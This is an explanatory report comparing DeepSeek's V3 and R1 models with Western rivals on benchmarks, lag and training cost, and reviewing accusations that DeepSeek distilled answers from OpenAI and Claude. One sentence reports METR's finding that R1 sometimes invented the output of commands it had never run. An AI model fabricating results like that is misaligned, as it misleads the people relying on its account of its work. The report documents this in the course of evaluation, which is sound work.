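DeepSeek was lean compared with OpenAI, but it was not small. According to Interconnects, even 20,000 to 50,000 A100 equivalents would put it among the organizations with the most computing power in the world. A year before ChatGPT came out, DeepSeek's parent company bought 10,000 AI chips, and very few start-ups had that kind of backing.

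## How close V3 and R1 came to the best Western models

V3 and R1 were cheap compared with OpenAI's models and nearly as good. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 roughly matched GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1 roughly matched o1. In early 2025, outside testers confirmed V3's strong results on science questions but found R1 well behind o1 on unfamiliar puzzles and long practical tasks.

### V3 against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

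The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 22 scores for the finished V3 and its rivals. Among these three models, V3 has the best score on 15, Claude on five and GPT-4o on two. A selection, in percent:

| Test | What it tests | V3 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | broad academic knowledge | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder academic questions | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
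| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 | harder competition mathematics | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | recent programming contest problems | 40.5 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions in English | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
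| Chinese SimpleQA | short factual questions in Chinese | 64.8 | 59.3 | 51.3 |
| FRAMES | questions about long documents | 73.3 | 80.5 | 72.5 |

V3's biggest leads were in mathematics, where its training included answers from an early R1-type model. It was weaker on a test of factual recall in English. DeepSeek attributes this to devoting more of the training to Chinese knowledge, and V3 beat both rivals on the Chinese version of the test.

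V3's other weakness was practical software engineering, where Claude fixed about a fifth more bugs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei agreed that V3 came close to the best American models on some important tasks, but said Claude remained much better at real-world coding. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he had an interest in saying this, but DeepSeek's own bug-fixing scores support his claim about coding.

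V3's lead on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems, did not hold on a later set. The December figures cover problems published from August to November 2024. A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* reported scores for a set that ran to January 2025, on which V3 fell to 36.2 and Claude rose to 38.9.

### R1 against o1

DeepSeek published 11 scores on which R1 and o1 can be compared:

| Test | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
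|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | broad academic knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | reasoning about a text | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | recent programming contest problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces, percentile | programming contests against people | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Codeforces, rating | the same contests | 2029 | 2061 |
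| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several programming languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |

As Epoch AI pointed out, o1 wins six of the 11 results, but two of those are for Codeforces, so R1 and o1 each lead on five of the ten separate tests. On average, o1's leads are larger, at 6.2 points compared with 1.3 for R1's, mainly because of SimpleQA and Aider-Polyglot. The AIME has 30 questions, so R1's lead there amounts to less than a fifth of one question.

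DeepSeek also copied o1's scores from official reports instead of running the model itself, because it had trouble getting access from mainland China. Differences in how the two companies ran the tests could easily account for a point or two. Epoch AI expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because developers tend to publish results that make their own models look good. Still, even Amodei wrote that R1 and o1 had similar results.

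Users also liked R1. On 24 January 2025, it shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. This ranking adjusted for the length and formatting of the answers, and it included only four days of votes for R1.

### What DeepSeek's comparisons left out

The GPT-4o in DeepSeek's tables was the original version from May 2024, seven months older than V3. OpenAI had updated it in August and November, and DeepSeek had access to both updates, since it used them in a separate test of how well models judge other models' answers. The May version scored 84.7 on that test, the August version 86.7 and the November version 84.6. Because the newer versions did not always score higher, it is unclear how much using the May version helped V3 in the comparison.

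Leaving o1 out of V3's comparison mattered more, because OpenAI had already released o1 and it was far better at the hardest problems. It scored 79.2% on the AIME against V3's 39.2%, and 75.7% on GPQA Diamond against 59.1%. DeepSeek claimed the lead in mathematics only among models without a long chain of thought, which was accurate. V3 was therefore close to the best ordinary chat models, but not to the best models overall.

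R1's comparison had gaps too. It included no Google model, although Google had released an experimental reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024. That same month OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and published some of its results, but the public could not use it until April 2025. R1 was therefore close to the best released models in January 2025, but not to the best model known to exist.

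### Independent tests

Developers' own scores can also be too high because test questions are in the training data. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared ten words in a row with a test question or its solution. It acknowledged that this does not catch paraphrased questions, and that tests published before 2024 might be affected. Newer or unpublished questions are a better check.

DeepSeek ran one such check itself, on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, and o1 solved 12.0. R1's score of 75% was slightly below its 79.8% on the previous year's competition, so its mathematical ability was clearly real. V3 fell much further, from 39% to 22%, but 15 problems are too few to tell whether it had seen some of the older ones during training.

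METR, a research organization that measures how well AI models carry out tasks on their own, checked whether V3's science score came from memorized answers. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports how V3 did on the original GPQA Diamond questions, on versions paraphrased by o1, and on 18 questions that GPQA's creators had never published. A model that had memorized the answers should do worse on the last two sets. V3 did about as well on the paraphrased questions as on the originals, and around 10% better on the unpublished ones. On all three sets it was comparable to the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and better than GPT-4o.

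METR mainly tested the models on practical tasks in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, most of them unpublished. The models worked through these by typing commands into a computer and reacting to the results. METR also timed human experts on most of the tasks. It then calculated the task length, in human working time, at which a model's chance of success fell to 50%.

V3's result was about 30 minutes, level with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and well ahead of GPT-4o, but behind o1 and the October version of Claude.

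In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), R1 reached about 35 minutes, surprisingly close to V3, which reached just under 33 on the same tasks. Reasoning training had hardly helped, although OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had been far ahead of GPT-4o. R1 did slightly better than o1-preview and much worse than the October version of Claude.

The gap was wider in AI research. METR tested models on six difficult machine learning problems where an agent can keep improving its score. With 16 hours per problem, R1 did about as well as o1 did in one hour. R1 was roughly level with V3 and GPT-4o.

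METR may have underestimated both models, because the results depend on the software that turns a model into an agent. With less than a week of work on that software, METR noticeably improved R1's results on its practice tasks. V3 often repeated the same failed action, and R1 sometimes invented the output of a command it had never run. METR thought some basic training in using tools could help both models considerably. The tests are therefore a good measure of how useful the released models were for such work, but less so of how useful DeepSeek could have made them.

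ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a competition for AI systems, tested R1 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a rule that transforms one colored grid into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gives scores on puzzles that the foundation keeps off the internet. OpenAI's models appear several times because they can reason for a shorter or longer time:

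| Model | Puzzles solved | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3 preview, low effort | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 |
| o3 preview, high effort | 87.5% | 57 million | $3,400 |

In an earlier round of ARC Prize tests, GPT-4o had scored 5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and o1-preview 18%. R1 therefore did slightly worse than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The full o1 beat R1 partly by reasoning for longer, but it was also ahead at low effort, when it used about as many tokens as R1. The preview of o3 scored far higher, though at a cost per puzzle that few customers would pay.

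R1 came closest to o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where DeepSeek had given it the most reinforcement learning. It had received little of this training in software engineering, and it could not yet use tools such as search engines.

### How many months behind

Researchers often express such differences as a capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a follower's model matching it. This lag is hard to measure because companies release models only every few months and two models almost never score exactly the same. The blogger scaling01 describes three solutions in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Counting from the leading model that scored just below the follower makes the lag too long, while counting from the one just above makes it too short. The third method, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit a smooth trend line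 through each side's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

On METR's general tasks, for example, R1 scored between o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, and the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October. The leading labs must have passed R1's level between those dates. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, so it was three to a little over four months behind.

METR put the gap at seven months. That estimate is hard to derive from the general tasks alone, but on the AI research problems R1 only roughly matched GPT-4o, which was eight months older. METR's estimate falls between the gaps on the two sets of tasks.

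Epoch AI later built the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score so that models can be compared on one trend line. Since September 2024 the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a model that is 3.5 points behind is about three months behind. But the scores are not very precise. The 90% confidence interval for o1-mini, a small version of o1, is five points wide, which is more than four months of progress.

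Even on one index, the size of the lag depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by three months on average, and by about seven points. At 14 points a year, seven points would take six months to gain. The two estimates probably differ because the score gap keeps growing while a follower prepares its next release, and a lag measured only on release days misses that growth.

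The early estimates for V3 and R1 all compare them with released models:

| Estimate | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall judgement | V3 | about 6 months |
| METR, unpublished tasks | V3 | 6 months |
| Amodei, from training to training | V3 | 7–10 months |
| METR, unpublished tasks | R1 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek's benchmarks, if R1 matched o1 | R1 | about 1 month |

Most of the apparent disagreement between Epoch AI and Amodei about V3 comes from the dates they used. Amodei counted from when Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he put at nine to 12 months before his essay of late January 2025, or between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released the model in June, two to five months later. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December and released it almost immediately, about a month after the middle of the run.

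V3 came out six months after the June release of Claude. Adding Anthropic's delay of two to five months and subtracting DeepSeek's delay of one month gives seven to ten months, which matches Amodei's range. He and Epoch AI therefore agree fairly well on which generation of American models V3 resembled.

Release dates show what the public could use, but training dates are better for judging how far behind DeepSeek's research was, because a company may keep a finished model to itself for months. Outsiders rarely know training dates, and in this case they have to rely on Amodei's account.

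Whether V3 had fully caught up with Claude remains disputed. Amodei thought Claude was still notably ahead, which would make the lag longer than the range he gave. METR found V3 level with the June version of Claude on general tasks but substantially worse at AI research. Epoch AI's figure was one researcher's impression from comparing V3's base model with models from the leading labs, not a calculation.

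V3 was about six months behind the best Western models, a reasonable estimate given that Epoch AI and METR reached it by different methods. R1 was about a month behind in competition mathematics but perhaps eight months behind in AI research. Neither model was unusually close by later standards. Epoch AI found that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 months. But METR noted that before V3, open-weight models had been much further behind on its tasks.

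### What the price shows

R1 differed from o1 far more in price than in quality. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, including its chain of thought. OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Many people took this as further proof that DeepSeek had found a way to build AI for a tiny fraction of the usual cost.

Epoch AI thought that most of the price difference between o1 and R1 was OpenAI's profit margin, and that DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to what it cost to run. Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm this, because the company had not published o1's size. It is plausible, though, since OpenAI had faced little competition in reasoning models until then and DeepSeek had no investors pressing for revenue.

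Because R1's weights are open, other companies could run the same model and set their own prices. On METR's tasks, R1 matched the leading models of seven months earlier, and METR found it to be between five and 28 times cheaper than them, depending on which company ran it. ARC Prize's costs imply that it paid about $10 per million tokens for R1, more than four times DeepSeek's price, presumably because it used another company's servers. These other companies charged more than DeepSeek even though they had not paid to train R1. They may have wanted a higher margin, or run the model less efficiently than the engineers who designed it.

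DeepSeek's own prices also support this. R1 and V3 have the same architecture and number of parameters, so writing a token takes about the same amount of computing in each, apart from the extra work caused by R1's longer texts. Yet DeepSeek priced R1 at twice V3's normal price of $1.10. In January 2025, it was selling V3 at a discount for about $0.30.

Training adds little to the price of a token if the developer sells enough of them, because it pays for training only once. If DeepSeek sold one trillion tokens, it would need to charge $5.90 per million to recover the $5.9 million for the final runs of V3 and R1. If it sold 100 trillion, it would need about six cents per million. A low price could therefore come from a model that was cheap to train or from an expensive one with many users.

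## Why following cost less than leading

V3 came out about half a year after the American models it resembled. The delay alone saved DeepSeek money, because the cost of training a model to a given level falls quickly. DeepSeek also knew from other people's work which ideas were worth trying. American companies and officials have accused it of taking a further shortcut by training its models on answers from American ones.

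The falling cost of training can explain much, and perhaps all, of the gap between the cost of V3 and that of its American rivals. Borrowed knowledge probably saved a lot too, but mainly on experiments, which the $5.6 million figure excludes. There is little evidence that V3 or R1 performed as well as they did because of answers copied from other models.

### Amodei's calculation

In his essay of January 2025, Amodei argued that V3 cost about what people in the field should have expected. Models get better in a fairly predictable way as developers spend more computing on training them. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less. Amodei wrote that the leading companies regularly find small improvements that save a factor of about 1.2, sometimes one that saves a factor of 2, and once in a while one that saves a factor of 10. He guessed that such improvements, together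 with better hardware, cut the cost of reaching a given level about 4 times a year. His argument then has three steps:

1. American labs had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o roughly a year earlier, so an equally good model should now cost 3 to 4 times less.
2. V3 was not quite as good. Amodei put the difference at a factor of about 2 in computing, meaning that the American labs could have reached V3's level with half as much.
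3. Four times two is eight, so it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost 8 times less than the American models.

He also disclosed that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train", and that its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model. Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, so if Sonnet cost less than that, V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted. Amodei judged V3's cost to be "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

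The Sonnet figure comes from Amodei alone, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, remarked that he had not seen it anywhere else. Amodei also had reasons to play V3 down. He runs a competitor, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips. A real breakthrough by DeepSeek would have made those controls harder to defend. If Sonnet had cost $100 million, V3 would have been 18 times cheaper and far ahead of his trend. Still, tens of millions is plausible, since Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train GPT-4o implies that its final training run cost $16 million to $81 million.

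The dates are a weaker point, because by Amodei's own account only seven to ten months separated the training of Sonnet and V3. A cost that falls by a factor of 4 each year falls by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. Doubling this to allow for V3's lower quality means Sonnet should have cost 4.5 to 6.3 times as much as V3. If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million, it actually cost 3.6 to 9 times as much. V3 could therefore have been somewhat ahead of the trend or somewhat behind it.

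The factor of 2 for quality is hard to check because the difference is so small. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into one capability score, which is 1.77 for GPT-4o, 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.97 for the October version. By the study's central estimate, doubling the training compute adds only about 0.12, less than the difference between the two versions of Claude. METR found that V3 matched the June version on general tasks but was worse at AI research, so one could reasonably include the factor or leave it out. Without it, V3 beat Amodei's trend if Sonnet cost more than about $18 million.

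### How fast costs fall

Researchers' estimates of the trend range from about 2 times a year to 60 times, partly because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares Amodei's guess with two measured estimates and finds that all three imply a halving every six to eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists four estimates, three of them between 2.5 and 3.2 times a year. One of those three compares 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Another measures the fall in the price of using open-weight models, excluding the part due to cheaper hardware.

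*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a faster rate, with the computing needed for a fixed score falling by a factor of about 6 each year. It first compares models within families of Llama models that Meta trained in the same way with different amounts of computing, and finds that multiplying the computing by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 to the score on average. It then finds that the leading models improved by 0.297 a year beyond what their extra computing would explain. The yearly factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Only three families had enough data. Taken separately, they give factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

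Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50, because most estimates miss much of the progress in post-training. It also says so high a rate is hard to believe, since it would make V3 about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not all that different. Epoch AI thinks better training data accounts for much of the progress.

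Another reason may be that some inventions save more computing as models get larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular improvements and found that together the improvements cut the computing needed by a factor of less than 10. The large gains came from two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing used. One was replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one.

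These results, extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, imply that efficiency rose 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or by a factor of about 2.1 a year. The two changes account for 88% of that rise on a logarithmic scale. However, Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the largest budgets in the extrapolation.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small developers gain much less from published ideas than large ones do. DeepSeek was large by this measure, since V3's pre-training used about 250 times as much computing as the study assumes for a notable 2023 model. It could therefore achieve savings that a university group could not.

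The estimate that best fits DeepSeek's situation is also the highest. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis from December 2025, measures how much computing later models needed to match a level another model had already reached. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell by a factor of 16 a year under one averaging method and nearly 60 under another. For example, seven and a half months after Qwen2.5 72B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with about a tenth of the computing. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on the outputs of earlier models and already know that the goal is achievable.

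The method's results vary widely with the level of capability, though, from 2 to 30,000 times a year. A critic objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, and that reasoning models make up for less training by writing longer answers. The critic also blamed the high result on two inefficient early models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, but removing them lowered the larger average only to 44 and left the smaller one at 16. The analysis's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

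The table shows how many times cheaper than Sonnet a model trained seven to ten months later would be at each of these rates. The actual ratio was between 3.6 and 9.

| Fall per year | Source of the rate | Expected saving if V3 equaled Sonnet | Expected saving if V3 was weaker by a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.5–1.9 times | 3.1–3.7 times |
| 3 times | typical of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 1.9–2.5 | 3.8–5.0 |
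| 4 times | Amodei | 2.2–3.2 | 4.5–6.3 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8–4.5 | 5.7–8.9 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 3.8–6.8 | 7.7–13.6 |
| 20 times | *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 5.7–12.1 | 11.5–24.3 |

### Did V3 beat the trend?

At the two slowest rates, V3 clearly beat the trend if it was as good as Sonnet, and probably beat it even if it was weaker. At Epoch AI's rate of 10 times a year, V3 was at best slightly ahead of the trend if it was weaker than Sonnet.

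The comparison with GPT-4o is more favorable to DeepSeek. V3 came out seven months later and scored higher on most of DeepSeek's tests, using an estimated 3 to 15 times less computing. Taken at face value, this means the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 7 to 100 per year. However, the amount of computing used for GPT-4o is uncertain, and OpenAI also built it to handle images and speech, which V3 cannot handle.

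The passage of time doesn't explain V3's advantage over models of the same age. V3 did better than Qwen2.5 72B, which came out only about three months earlier, and used 2.4 times less arithmetic. Amodei's figure of 4 includes gains from newer hardware, but DeepSeek did not have that benefit, since its chips were of the same generation as those Meta used for Llama 3.1. Amodei credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations", mostly in engineering efficiency.

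Those innovations do not contradict his argument, because the trend is made up of such improvements. DeepSeek found some of V3's methods itself and took others from published work. Multiplying the saving from V3's design by the saving from time would therefore count the same improvements twice. At Amodei's rate, V3 may have cost between a quarter of what the trend predicted and almost twice that prediction. Even a quarter would be a very good result for one model, but it is far from doing for $6 million what had cost others billions.

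The trend can also change speed, so Amodei's calculation may not hold for later followers. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed how well 13 of OpenAI's base models predicted text from the company's own code. Since February 2026, prediction error has been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. That rate includes the effect of any additional computing, so it does not directly measure falling costs.

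### Knowing what works

By the time DeepSeek trained R1, OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning training worked. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning training improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. DeepSeek got much of that benefit for the $294,000 it spent on R1.

Amodei wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" o1, and thought several companies could do the same if they had a strong base model. All of them were still spending so little on reasoning training that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected this to be temporary, because companies were already working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

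DeepSeek knew from o1 that the goal was reachable, but it had to work out its own method because OpenAI had not published one and o1 did not show users its full reasoning. Knowing that a goal is reachable can help a lab with few chips to spare a lot. DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning, on smaller models, had failed, and a lab that didn't know about o1 might have given up at that point.

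Much of what went into V3 was public. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to two changes, both of which had appeared in open papers before DeepSeek existed. Several of V3's other techniques built on published work.

Finding such ideas is expensive because, as Barnett (2025) points out, researchers need computing power to develop new algorithms and to check that they work. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an invention whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small model, so a lab might have to spend heavily to learn its value. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Followers spend less because they mostly read about the ideas that worked, after the leaders have paid to test the ones that failed.

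Nearly all of this saving comes from experiments rather than the final training run. No one can measure it, because even DeepSeek can't know how many failed experiments it avoided.

DeepSeek then made it easier for others to follow by publishing its methods in detail. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". Amodei expected the leading American labs to adopt any of DeepSeek's ideas they had not already discovered, and to use them in models costing billions.

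### Training on rivals' answers

Distillation can save a great deal of computing. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training computing. Part of such a saving comes from not counting the cost of training the larger model. If DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models on a large scale, OpenAI would in effect have paid for part of V3 or R1.

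Press reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, Scientific American recounts. OpenAI set out accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using American models' outputs to train R1's successor, as part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, a Reuters story, quotes the memo as saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect these outputs. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Reuters.

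Anthropic published more specific charges 11 days later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic said it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
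| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the total. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would be useful for training a reasoning model, and to score answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It did not name V3 or R1, or say which models DeepSeek had trained with the answers.

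In written testimony to the same House committee, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) stated as fact that DeepSeek had used distillation to create R1. He added that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used external data to improve the model. But the R1 paper describes reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek's own models and, in some cases, edited by people, so it is hardly an admission of the distillation he alleged.

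The accusations continued through the autumn of 2026. The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies of distilling American models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). OpenAI's complaint at the end of September was against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A month later, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described reports that both companies had trained newer models on outputs of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI developed long after R1 came out.

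During Nature's peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek answered the original charge by telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3-Base, like most language models, had trained on web pages, including any AI-written text they contained. As Scientific American reports it, the denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, which leaves open whether DeepSeek used other kinds of answers or other companies' models. DeepSeek did not publish the training data that would settle the matter.

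Sun found the reply "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's examples. But he thought other labs' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's method was good enough without them.

The accusers' evidence is also hard to check. Anthropic described how it had identified the accounts but did not publish the records. It claimed that the Chinese labs' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but did not measure how much the copied answers had improved any model. It also wanted to defend export controls, and says that people who overlook distillation wrongly judge them ineffective. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that the disclosures do not show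 how large a part distillation plays in Chinese AI.

### Could copying explain V3 or R1?

Copying is not needed to explain R1's reasoning ability. R1-Zero became good at mathematics by learning from its own attempts. V3-Base could already have picked up some reasoning habits from AI-written web pages, but DeepSeek's method also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, although that model remained far weaker than R1. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced o1, so it cannot have learned from o1's answers. DeepSeek also could not simply have collected o1's reasoning, which was hidden.

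Copied answers could still have helped in smaller ways, since fine-tuning can work with as few as 1,000 examples, the number used for s1. A collection of 150,000 exchanges, the size Anthropic described, could be quite useful for fine-tuning.

Training on 150,000 exchanges would make almost no difference to pre-training, V3's main expense. Even at a generous 5,000 tokens each, they would total 750 million tokens, or 0.005% of the 14.8 trillion used to train V3. AI-written text from the web could have made up a much larger share, but any developer who trained on recent web pages got some of that too. The finished V3 did benefit from distillation, but the known case was distillation from DeepSeek's own early reasoning model.

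The studies of falling costs also suggest that a follower can save a lot without copying. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded models known to be distilled and still found a roughly sixfold fall each year, though developers often do not disclose distillation. Epoch AI thinks rapid progress makes it less surprising that DeepSeek's R1 got close to o1 within months, "especially if there was a lot of distillation involved".

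### Working back from a follower's bill

V3's final run cost $5.6 million, seven to ten months after Sonnet's, so Sonnet could have cost anywhere from $9 million to $135 million. The low estimate assumes that costs fall by a factor of 2.1 a year and that the two models were equally good. The high estimate assumes that costs fall by a factor of 20 a year and that V3 was weaker by a factor of 2. Amodei's figure of a few tens of millions lies inside this range, but the range is too wide for anyone to have derived his figure from V3's cost.

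Even an accurate cost figure for Sonnet would cover only its final training run, and final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. DeepSeek paid for its own experiments, but it didn't have to pay for experiments whose results it could read in a paper or infer from o1's success.

A company that wants to be first cannot wait for costs to fall. To reach V3's level in early 2024, DeepSeek would have had to pay early 2024 costs, without some of the methods it later used. By the time a level becomes cheap to reach, the leaders have usually passed it. Amodei wrote that companies respond to efficiency gains by spending more, because a better model is worth so much to them. DeepSeek spent the $5.6 million training a model to a level that others had already reached, so the figure is not an estimate of what the first company to get there had to spend.

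## Whether DeepSeek and other small labs stayed close, and what it cost them

By December 2026, small Chinese labs were still months behind the best released American models. Estimates of the gap for the best of these labs ranged from about three months overall to six or seven in cybersecurity. DeepSeek no longer made the best open-weight model. It had tripled its training compute to stay close. It had also lost researchers, had a training run fail, and started looking for outside investors.

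V3 and R1 are only two results, and both could have been luck. DeepSeek's later models and those of similar labs help show whether such results can be repeated. For each model, the relevant measures are how many months its capabilities lagged behind those of released models and what resources its developer needed.

### More than a year with a model of V3's size

After R1, DeepSeek spent more than a year improving models with V3's 671 billion parameters. It released R1-0528, an update to R1, in May 2025, V3.1 in August, and V3.2 in December.

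That September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One of the American models matched V3.1's performance at a 35% lower average cost, so R1's large price advantage over o1 did not extend to every American model. The announcement was not neutral, since it quoted US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates".

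DeepSeek's own engineers also worried about the gap, writing in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the distance between open and closed models "appears to be widening". They gave three reasons: open models used a form of attention that was too slow for long texts, their developers used too little computing for post-training, and as agents the models were worse at following instructions and handling unfamiliar tasks.

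With V3.2, DeepSeek tried to fix all three without training a new base model. The computation required for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2 first gives every earlier token a quick, rough score, then applies full attention only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about one in 60. Adapting V3.1 to this method took 944 billion tokens of further training, about 6% of the number used to pre-train V3.

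DeepSeek also spent more than 10% of the pre-training cost on post-training, compared with about 5.5% for R1. Much of the new work went into agents, for which DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 tasks.

In DeepSeek's tests, V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. A variant that reasoned for longer matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro and reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But V3.2 still trailed the leading closed models in world knowledge. DeepSeek attributed this to "fewer total training FLOPs", which implies that a training run on V3's scale was no longer enough to match them.

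### V4 and its training compute

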